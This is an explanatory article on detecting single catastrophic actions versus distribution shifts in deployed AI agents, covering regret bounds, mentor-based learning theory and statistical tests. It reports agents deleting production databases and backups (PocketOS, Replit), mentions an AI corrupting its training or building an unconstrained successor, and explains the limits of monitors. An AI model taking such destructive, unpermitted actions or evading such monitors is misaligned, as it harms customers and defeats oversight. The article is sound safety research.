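# Detecting one catastrophic action versus detecting a shift across many: anomaly and distribution-shift detection when stakes are high

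## Two kinds of alarm for a deployed AI system

Anomaly detection looks for observations that do not fit the pattern of earlier ones. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find machines that are about to fail. Distribution-shift detection uses a batch of recent observations to test whether the process that produced them has changed since an earlier period. Both are older than modern AI, and people now use them to monitor deployed AI systems.

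An AI system still needs monitoring after release, even if it was tested beforehand. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that pre-release tests mostly run in controlled settings, and that an AI system may behave differently when given the same input twice. They also describe the field's common terminology as nascent, so we first define a few terms.

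### Episodes, actions and the reference set

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that administers databases for its customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A customer might ask the agent to add a column for phone numbers or explain why the invoices table has become slow.

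An *action* is a single step with an effect outside the model, such as a database command, a payment or a message. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent on one task, from the customer's request to the last action, and may contain one action or several hundred. The difference matters because the same action can be fine in one episode and ruinous in another. Deleting a table, for example, is routine once the agent has copied its contents elsewhere. But observers cannot always see the whole episode. Anthropic could follow entire sessions in its own coding product, but for agents its customers had built, it could examine only one tool call at a time and had no reliable way to join the calls into sessions.

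The company's agent completes one million episodes a day. About one in a million would end in an irrecoverable deletion of data and its backups if nobody stopped it. That averages one such episode a day, with none on some days and two or three on others.

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but accidents of this kind do happen. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, unlike in the irrecoverable deletion imagined here. Fortune (2025) had reported an earlier accident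 in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

Irreversible actions are much more common than catastrophes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of about a million tool calls were irreversible, and gave the example of sending an email to a customer. A rule that stopped every irreversible action would therefore stop a lot of ordinary work.

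To judge whether an episode is unusual, the company compares it with a *reference set*, a collection of past episodes that it takes to be normal, such as the thirty million from last month. At a rate of one in a million, about thirty of those episodes would include disastrous deletions, and the company has to find and remove them from the set. This is manageable for deletions because customers who lose their data complain, but it would be much harder for damage that nobody had noticed yet.

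Any such collection is drawn from a *probability distribution*, which is the set of possible episodes together with how often each occurs. If six requests in ten ask for a report, three change some data and one reorganises a table, those shares are a crude distribution. A *distribution shift* is a change in those shares, or in anything else about how often different episodes occur. A single day's episodes will rarely match the shares exactly, just as a hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly fifty heads, so a small difference between today and last month may be due to chance.

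### The score

A *detector* is a program that gives each episode a numerical score. The higher the score, the less the episode resembles the reference set. In the example, the scores of normal episodes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. About 68 in 100 normal episodes score between −1 and 1, about 95 in 100 score between −2 and 2, and only about one in 740 scores above 3.

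An *anomaly* is an episode that lies far from the bulk of the reference set, which here means one with a high score. The bell curve doesn't determine the cutoff for a high score, so someone has to choose it. Real scores rarely fit a bell curve this neatly, but assuming they do makes it possible to count alarms.

With a million scores arriving every day, the company can put two different questions to them.

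### Has today's collection changed?

In *aggregate detection*, the company compares all of today's scores with those of the reference set. This gives one verdict about today's episodes as a group. Either they differ from the reference set by more than chance would explain, or there is no good evidence that they do.

Say the company installs a new version of the agent, and the average score rises from 0 to 0.1 and stays there. A single episode with a score of 0.1 is too ordinary for anyone to pick out for inspection. But the average of a million normal scores is very close to 0, so an average of 0.1 over a whole day means that something has changed.

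Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compare a sample from the old source of data with one from the new and test whether both come from the same distribution. They state that this approach cannot settle whether any particular example belongs to the old distribution or a new one. One of their methods can list the examples most typical of the change, which helps an investigator, but the test result applies only to the sample as a whole. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, find a similar limit when they define "out of distribution", the usual term for data unlike a model's training data. Under the least ambiguous definition they can offer, a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on that set drops below a chosen level, so the term doesn't apply to a single image.

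The comparison gives an answer only after enough episodes have run. If the company makes it every evening, the day's actions have already taken effect, and the result can help only with later episodes. An alarm is a reason to investigate. Customers may want more reports because tax season has begun, or the new version of the agent may have stopped making a copy before it alters a table. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift all the time in practice and that many of the changes are benign, so the alarm alone does not establish that anything is wrong. If the company finds a fault, it can retrain the agent on recent episodes or go back to the old version. Retraining is a good remedy when stakes are low, which in Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* means that no small number of decisions matters much, but it cannot restore a customer's database that is already gone.

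Companies do not always fix the problems their monitors find. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions.

### Is this episode safe to let run?

The company can also take one episode by itself and decide whether to let it continue. This is *per-episode detection*. The input is a single episode, or as much of it as has happened so far together with the action the agent is about to take. The output is an alarm, or no alarm, for that episode. The reference set still matters, because it determines what counts as a high score. Rabanser and colleagues note that testing for a shift becomes anomaly detection when the new sample shrinks to one example.

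A detector for a single catastrophic action has to raise the alarm before the action takes effect. The whole accident at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an alarm ten seconds after the start would have been useful only as a record. Either the detector has to be fast enough, or the system has to hold the action back until the score is ready.

When an alarm sounds, the company blocks the action and passes the episode to a person for review, who may find nothing wrong and release it. Blocking is usually the cautious choice, but not always. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, mentions settings in which even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. Blocking can also cause less serious harm. If the company stops a database agent halfway through moving a customer's records to a new format,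 the customer may be left with a database that works in neither the old format nor the new one.

This detector can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an alarm on a normal episode. If the company sets the alarm to sound at any score above 3, about 1,350 of a million normal episodes will set it off each day, because the tail of the bell curve extends past 3. The *false-positive rate*, the share of normal episodes that raise an alarm, is then about 0.135%. A *miss* is a catastrophic episode that raises no alarm. If the day's one catastrophic episode scores 2.4, the agent carries out the deletion and nobody finds out until the customer calls. The *miss rate* is the share of catastrophic episodes that raise no alarm. It depends on how catastrophic episodes score, which can't be worked out from the bell curve of normal scores.

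Aggregate tests can also raise false alarms and miss real changes. But a false alarm about a whole day's episodes takes some hours of an analyst's time and doesn't hold up a customer's work, as a false alarm about a single episode does.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) makes a related distinction between two settings for scoring single episodes. In the offline setting, the developer collects bad behaviour as it turns up and uses it to improve the detector over time. In the online setting, the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it appears, which the paper describes as the harder, high-stakes problem. Irrecoverable deletion of a database belongs in the online setting, because the data is already lost by the time the developer has a first example to learn from.

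### Unusual inputs, unusual processes and harmful actions

The score measures difference from the reference set rather than harm, which is what the company cares about. Anomaly detection is worth trying because the two often occur together. But an odd request, an odd way of arriving at an answer and a damaging action can each occur without the other two.

**An unusual input.** An Icelandic museum signs up and asks, in Icelandic, for a list of its whaling photographs. Nothing in the reference set resembles this request, but the agent handles it like any other, reading the table and returning the list. Guérin and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition, in which a model still recognizes a cat in a photograph brightened far beyond anything in the training data. A monitor that rejected the photograph would correctly flag it as unusual but discard a correct answer. They count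 that as a false positive because they judge a monitor by the errors it stops.

An AI system can produce an ordinary answer through an unusual internal process. Suppose a customer asks an agent whether last night's backup is complete, as thousands do every week. The agent's answer normally depends on the backup's contents, but this time the computation inside the model uses only the file's name and date. The agent answers "yes", which happens to be true, so no harm follows. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a name from one list appeared in the prompt, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when a name from another list appeared. On some questions the faulty rule also gives the right answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which process produced it, although the different names mean the input is not perfectly ordinary. ARC notes more generally that a model may behave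 anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on a strange one. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to examine the process directly and flag outputs that come from a different internal mechanism than usual.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They want to keep two kinds of monitor separate. A monitor for unusual data examines only the input and can run before the model does. The other kind uses the model's internal signals or its output, so it has to run afterwards. They want the two kept separate because, when the second kind raises an alarm, an operator can't be sure whether the picture was odd or the model misread an ordinary one.

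**A harmful action.** A customer asks the agent to delete an old test database, a routine request. The agent looks up the name, confirms that the customer has permission and deletes the database. But a technician had swapped two labels by mistake the week before, and the name now points to the live data and its only backup. The result is catastrophic, although neither the request nor the agent's process was unusual. Guérin and colleagues show a similar failure on a small scale, in which a model labels an unaltered test image of a frog as a ship. The PocketOS deletion is a less clear example. The agent was working in a test environment, and the storage it deleted turned out to be tied to the live database. But Live Science also reports that the agent used an access key from an unrelated file, which a detector that scored each action might well have flagged.

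With the swapped labels, there would have been nothing unusual in the request or in how the agent handled it. The danger came from what the name referred to, and a detector could have caught it only if its inputs included that information. Dario and colleagues face the same problem with aircraft. A picture of a runway does not always show whether the aircraft is inside the approach path that engineers designed the system for, so one of their monitors ignores the picture and checks the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from separate sensors.

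## Why the cost of a single mistake decides what must be detected

Retraining the database agent can't restore data it has already deleted, so the company can rely on averages only if no single decision does much damage. Paul Christiano's definition of low stakes expresses that condition as a formula, which shows how quickly averages stop protecting the company as individual mistakes become more harmful.

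### Christiano's definition

The agent makes T decisions, one after another. Christiano writes U_t(y) for the expected utility if the agent outputs y at decision t and a perfectly aligned agent, one that acts as its developers intend, handles everything afterwards. Utility measures how good the outcome is, and can be counted in dollars here. The difference in U_t between the best output and the worst is the most harm decision t can do by itself, excluding damage that an aligned agent could repair later. Rho (ρ) is an upper limit on that difference across all decisions.

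The *latency*, k, is the number of decisions between collecting data and deploying a model retrained on it. With k = 100, the model that makes decision 1,100 has learned from decisions 1 to 1,000.

The goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the utility that an aligned model would have achieved. Learning theorists call the shortfall *regret*. The O means "up to a constant factor", which the examples below ignore. Because the limit on regret grows with the square root of T, four times as many decisions allow only twice the regret, so the average regret allowed per decision shrinks.

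Suppose a mistake costs at most 1 dollar, k is 100 and the agent makes 100 million decisions. The square root of 100 million is 10,000, so the limit is 1 × 100 × 10,000 = 1 million dollars, or one cent per decision. Most businesses could accept that. Now suppose one decision can do a billion dollars of damage and everything else stays the same. The limit becomes 10¹⁵ dollars, several times what the world economy produces in a year, so the guarantee is useless. The average would fall as the agent made more decisions, but getting back to one cent would take 10²⁶ decisions, which at a million a day is about twenty million times the age of the universe.

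A latency of 100 is also optimistic. If each of the database agent's million daily episodes counts as one decision, the agent makes 100 decisions in nine seconds. Retraining every night raises the latency k to about a million, and the formula then gives 10 billion dollars even when a mistake costs only 1 dollar. That is a hundred times what the agent would lose by getting every decision wrong. If k copies of the model take turns instead, each copy has its feedback by its next turn, and the total regret falls to about ρ√(kT). This is 10 million dollars, or ten cents per decision. Taking turns isn't enough when a mistake costs a billion dollars, because ρ still multiplies the whole expression.

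### How retraining absorbs a shift

To argue that retraining is enough, Christiano starts with an imaginary run in which an aligned model makes every decision, then replaces its decisions with the agent's real ones, one at a time and in order. The loss from replacing decision t is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), where y*_t is the aligned model's output and y_t is the agent's. After T replacements the imaginary run has become the real one, so these losses add up to the whole regret. This turns a question about long-run consequences into a sum of losses on single decisions, none larger than ρ.

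The rest comes from online learning, the theory of algorithms that have to perform well while they learn. Developers usually train neural networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which nudges the model's parameters after each example in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest. Call the step size η, the starting distance from the best parameters D, and the steepest slope of the loss G. The regret is then at most

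D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term comes from moving too slowly, and the second comes from overreacting to each new example. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances them and gives a total of DG√T, which is where the square root comes from. The slope G scales with the money at stake, so ρ enters through G. Christiano works through k = 1 and expects longer latencies to behave similarly.

This bound holds for any sequence of examples, even if they don't all come from one distribution. For example, tax season might arrive halfway through, and most customers might suddenly want reports. The agent handles the new requests badly at first, with each bad answer adding at most ρ to the total loss, but it improves after retraining, and nobody has to foresee the change. However, the simple version of the bound compares the agent with one fixed set of parameters, so it is more useful when the mix of requests changes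 than when the right answers change.

The proof also needs the loss to be *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so that a short step downhill is always a step towards the bottom. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and a step downhill can lead away from the best parameters, so the proof fails for the models that companies actually deploy. Christiano instead compares the agent with the best model that training can find. If training gets stuck, he argues, it should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. That seems reasonable, but the argument is heuristic, and he says that he would change his mind if experiments went the other way. The change also weakens the guarantee, because a company whose alternative is a human database administrator wants to know whether the agent does as well as that person, not whether it does as well as the best trainable model.

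In practice, training also needs a correct measure of how good each output was, and the AI must not be able to corrupt the training process before the retrained model is in place. Even when both conditions hold, harm can build up through many low-stakes decisions that nobody understands.

If the company retrains constantly, it doesn't strictly need an alarm. Aggregate detection becomes important when the company retrains only after noticing a change, because the episodes before the alarm then add to the latency. If it takes 50,000 episodes to notice a fault that costs 1 dollar each time, the company loses at most 50,000 dollars before it starts to respond. If the fault can delete a customer's only copy of its data, that may happen in the first episode.

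An agent's tools largely determine ρ. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot. A user can still correct a chatbot's false statement, but if the same model has tools, its error may delete a record or complete a payment. Since ρ is a maximum, permission to delete backups raises it for the whole deployment, even if the agent almost never uses that permission. Removing the permission lowers ρ again without any detector.

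The alternative is to treat actions differently according to how much harm a mistake would cause. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for a control layer between an agent and its tools, compares a search that the agent can easily repeat with an irreversible transfer of money, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. A rule based only on uncertainty would allow both or block both. The controller therefore estimates each action's consequences and reversibility as well as its chance of failure.

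### Multiplying the chances of survival

When a single failure is unacceptable, adding up losses is an odd way to measure performance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies payoffs instead. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is then the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

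A risk of one in a million per episode is too high for the database company, even though it gives an average payoff of 0.999999. The company runs a million episodes a day, so its chance of getting through the first day without a catastrophe is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%. Its chance of getting through the week is less than one in a thousand. For a 99% chance of getting through a year, the risk per episode would have to be about one in 36 billion.

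Standard online learning aims for *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the average regret per decision goes to zero. An agent that makes √T mistakes meets this standard. It makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions and 10,000 in a hundred million, so its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% while the number of mistakes rises tenfold. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one through the first 1,000 mistakes is about 1 in 23,000.

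Plaut and colleagues ask for *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. This is possible because the agent knows T at the start, so an agent with a billion steps ahead of it can be more cautious from the first step than an agent with a million. Risk still accumulates within each run, but the longer run ends with less of it in total.

Multiplying the chances of survival matters less here than requiring the total risk to stay small. The chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so keeping the sum small also keeps the chance of catastrophe small. The paper's algorithm achieves subconstant regret on both the product and the sum. Christiano's √T bound lets the total keep growing as T increases, which is acceptable when the losses are money but not when they are catastrophes.

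### Asking a mentor

An agent that learns only by trying things can't meet this standard, because it can't find out whether an untried action is disastrous except by taking it. So the model includes a *mentor*, for example a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. The agent may ask the mentor about the current input, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent gets no other feedback. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

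In general, if the rate at which an agent asks its mentor questions falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. Only an agent that keeps asking at a steady rate avoids this result.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is highest in the middle of the section.

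Mistakes can make catastrophe almost certain even when each one carries very little risk. Suppose an agent takes 100 million steps and asks 10,000 questions, with a million sections and the sensitivity constant L (introduced below) set to 1. It has asked about at most 1% of the sections, so it guesses nearly everywhere and is wrong about half the time. No wrong action carries a risk above one in two million, and the average is one in four million. But with about 50 million wrong actions, the agent has only about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is true even if the agent knows every input in advance.

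This is a worst case, and few real jobs have safety rules made of a million independent coin tosses. The positive result rules out such worlds with two assumptions. *Local generalization* requires advice for one input to be nearly as good for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ_t is the payoff at step t, then

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If an agent faces x but uses the advice for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If the mentor approved deleting one scratch table, deleting a very similar one should be almost as safe.

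The other assumption is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can reproduce. The rule "delete only if the backup is less than h hours old", with h unknown, belongs to a class of VC dimension 1. A class that can reproduce any list of coin tosses, however long, has an infinite dimension.

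The algorithm gives weights to candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of candidates that gave the wrong answer. Before it acts, it also measures the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks for help if that distance is above a threshold. The learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how harmful each one can be.

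If the agent takes 100 million steps and a single number describes each input, the bounds allow roughly 460 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake carries a risk of about one in 200,000, so the total risk beyond the mentor's is about 0.2%. To keep the risk this low, the agent asks for help up to 4.6 million times, or on about 5% of steps.

### When the agent also has a job to do

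An agent that only had to avoid catastrophe could succeed by doing very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where they cannot get back from some states. Its example is a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which.

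Under some earlier theories, an agent that chose Hell would get a perfect score, because no action available there is better than the ones it takes. The extension compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor, so an agent in Hell falls behind the mentor at every remaining step.

The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe, then shows that any algorithm with that guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T steps, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe, because one irreversible error can reduce the reward at every remaining step. If the total risk of catastrophe goes to zero, so does the average loss of reward. Both the regret in reward and the number of questions to the mentor grow sublinearly in T.

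### How realistic the assumptions are

In the extension, the upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over 100 million steps, again without constants, the bound is 1% for one dimension, 43% for ten and 91% for a hundred. Reaching 1% with ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, although a particular task may depend on far fewer. An agent might also do better in practice than the bounds imply. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that data collected beforehand could help a great deal. A reference set of episodes that experts had already checked might provide that data.

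According to the extension, local generalization can work even when a rule treats a 3 mm spot on an X-ray as harmless and a 3.1 mm spot as dangerous, because a good description of the situation would put those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, only to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

That moves the difficulty into the distance measure, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In the accident with the swapped database labels, the request looks just like earlier ones that the mentor approved, so the measured distance is close to zero and the agent doesn't ask. Dropping the assumption doesn't help either. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, and Plaut and colleagues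 prove that this is impossible even for some learnable policies.

The mentor has to be good as well, because the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. In the model the world waits for the answer, but a company would have to build that pause itself. Even if the agent asked only about irreversible actions, there could be many questions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which would mean 8,000 questions a day for the database company if each episode had one action.

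### Doing without a mentor, or without a distance

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and let the agent abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The loss can grow only gradually with distance from familiar inputs, so their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around those inputs, where it learns from mistakes with tolerable losses.

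They also prove that this caution is necessary. If enough inputs are very far from familiar ones, an agent that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret. But even a cautious agent can't safely learn whether acting is worthwhile if every input is far from familiar ones, and no algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret.

Real agents can't always abstain safely, however, because stopping halfway through a job can itself do harm. The model's losses are also irreparable only for a run of a given length, since a long enough run could make up for any of them. Liaw and Plaut list this among the model's limitations.

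*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also uses a mentor, but does not use a distance. Its agent is an idealized Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is here a large penalty. After a long period of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over.

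The agent provably never causes a catastrophe before a mentor does, as long as a short enough program could recognize that catastrophe. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program, so a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of more than 10³⁰. The expected number of times the mentor has to step in for safety is bounded however long the agent runs, but the bound grows in proportion to L. The guarantee is elegant, but when L is this large, we can learn little from it about how often a real agent would need help.

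Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that nobody can compute their agent exactly, and that it avoids both beneficial and dangerous novelty. It might build a successor without the same constraints.

In all of these models, a mathematical test determines when the agent needs help. Agents in use today often have to rely on their own sense of danger, which seems unreliable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of the unsafe actions it examined, and that 75% of those actions were irreversible. Noticing a mistake afterwards didn't help much either. In software engineering tasks, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In computer-use tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. An agent that sees no risk has no reason to ask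 for help, so a company that wants the protection of a mentor needs a detector that works even when the agent has no doubts.

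## How a change across many episodes is detected

The most important property of an aggregate detector is how many episodes it needs to detect a change, because every faulty episode before the alarm adds to the company's losses. This number depends on how large the change is compared with ordinary variation between episodes, and on how many false alarms the company will tolerate.

### Reducing each episode to a few numbers

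An episode can contain a long conversation and hundreds of commands, and statistical tests work poorly on data that complicated. Rabanser and colleagues therefore first reduce each example to a short list of numbers. For a database agent, the list might contain the number of commands, the share that change data, the running time and the anomaly score.

They tried several reductions on images. Principal components analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The best reduction overall used the *softmax outputs* of the developer's existing image classifier, which are the probabilities it gives to each label. This needed no new training, and a classifier with ten labels reduces each image to ten numbers.

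Reducing each episode to a short list loses information, so two different distributions of episodes can produce the same distribution of lists. When that happens, no number of episodes will reveal the difference. Rabanser and colleagues expect this to happen very rarely by accident, but they don't offer their method as a defence against someone who causes it deliberately.

A classifier's final output mostly keeps the information needed to choose a label. To lose less information, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, use a layer inside the network. They multiply the signal entering each connection in that layer by the connection's weight, then measure how far the resulting pattern lies from the average pattern for each class in the training data. With the same statistical test, this method detected changes in images better than the softmax outputs did, often by a wide margin.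 It brought no great improvement when only the mix of labels changed, as they had expected, because the outputs already summarize the labels well.

### Comparing the new batch with the reference set

A *two-sample test* measures how different two samples are, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both came from the same distribution. This frequency is the *p-value*. At the 5% significance level, the company raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, so false alarms occur on about one unchanged batch in twenty.

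The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares one number at a time, such as the anomaly score. For every possible value z, it takes the share of reference episodes that score z or less, F_p(z), and the same share for the new batch, F_q(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

If 50% of reference episodes score 0 or less but only 46% of today's do, the gap at that point is 0.04. The test doesn't require the distribution to have a particular shape, and it can detect changes in spread as well as in the average. If half the customers' jobs became simpler and the other half harder, the average score might stay the same while the gap grew.

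*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares whole lists of numbers at once. It needs a *kernel*, a function k that measures how similar two episodes are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical episodes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples. If x and x′ are different reference episodes, and y and y′ are different new ones, the statistic is

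MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

When nothing has changed, new episodes resemble the old ones as much as they resemble each other, so the terms in MMD² roughly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group but 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10.

To judge whether 0.10 is large, the company can pool all the episodes, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recompute the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give at least 0.10. Comparing a million new episodes with thirty million old ones would involve thirty trillion pairs, so the company would have to use samples. Rabanser and colleagues ran this test on at most 1,000 new images.

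Running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separately on each of ten numbers increases the chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this simple correction worked about as well as maximum mean discrepancy.

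### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose that the average anomaly score rises from 0 to 0.1, as it did after the new version of the agent, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. If the reference set is large enough to fix the old average exactly, a test for an increase at the 5% level raises an alarm when the new average exceeds 1.645/√n. To catch the change 90% of the time (a *power* of 90%), the company needs

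n = ((1.645 + 1.282)/0.1)² ≈ 857 episodes.

At a million episodes a day, the episodes needed for the test arrive in 74 seconds. With a single episode, the same test raises an alarm if the score is above 1.645. The chance of an alarm is 5% before the change and about 6% after it, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a change.

The number of episodes needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An increase of one standard deviation takes 9 episodes to detect, while an increase of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 3,400. If the company tests ten numbers with the Bonferroni correction and only one of them shifts, by 0.1, it needs about 1,490 episodes instead of 857. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also needs more, because it is designed to detect any kind of change. An increase of 0.1 opens a gap of 0.04 between the two curves, and the alarm threshold doesn't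 fall to 0.04 until the batch contains about 1,160 episodes.

With a full day of traffic, a million episodes, the test is too sensitive. It has a 90% chance of detecting an increase of only 0.003 standard deviations. Most pairs of days differ by more than that, so the company could get an alarm almost every evening even when nothing is wrong.

### Measured performance on images

Rabanser and colleagues tested their methods on two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the new images by adding noise, rotating them, removing one class or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran the tests at the 5% significance level on batches of 10 to 10,000 images and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

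The softmax outputs with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the Bonferroni correction did best. The table gives the share of shifts that this method detected.

| New images | All shifts | 10% of images altered | 100% of images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 86% |

These averages depend heavily on which alterations the experiment included. With 10,000 images, the method detected all of the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. The results are useful today mainly as a historical benchmark, since the images were tiny and the classifiers simple by current standards.

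Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers might work better when only 10% of images are affected, since rare anomalies can be missed in a large batch. Their test applies only to whole batches. They also looked for individual images whose removal would greatly raise the p-value, but found the results unremarkable.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the exercise on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They report AUROC, the chance that a random shifted batch scores higher than a random unshifted one (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). On one standard classifier, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs reached 0.61 with batches of 10 images, 0.89 with 100 and nearly 1 with 1,000.

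The paper's own method reached 0.95 with 50 images. It uses the reference set to choose nine or ten confidence cutoffs, such as one that about 40% of reference images exceed, and then checks whether too few of the new images exceed them. It stores only the cutoffs, so it can check a batch of ten in under a millisecond. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method took 95 seconds with a reference set of a million images, long enough for the database agent to run about 1,100 episodes.

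They also tried scoring each image by the classifier's confidence and comparing the average with the reference set's average. On the same classifier, this barely reached an AUROC of 0.9 even with 1,000 images. A large batch doesn't help much if the score discards most of the evidence of a change.

### Detecting a change as it happens

Episodes arrive one after another, so the company doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill. The standard method for streams is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If f₀ is the distribution of scores before the change and f₁ the one after it, CUSUM keeps a running total that starts at S₀ = 0:

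S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t))).

The company raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. Each score raises the total if it is more likely under f₁ than under f₀, and lowers it if it is less likely. To detect an increase in the average score from 0 to 0.1, the company adds 0.1x − 0.005 for each score x. Before the change, the average step is −0.005, so the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it is +0.005, so the total climbs. The total never goes below zero, so a month of normal episodes can't lower it so far that the alarm is delayed.

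The *detection delay* is the number of episodes between the change and the alarm. For CUSUM, it is approximately

log(mean number of episodes between false alarms) / D(f₁‖f₀).

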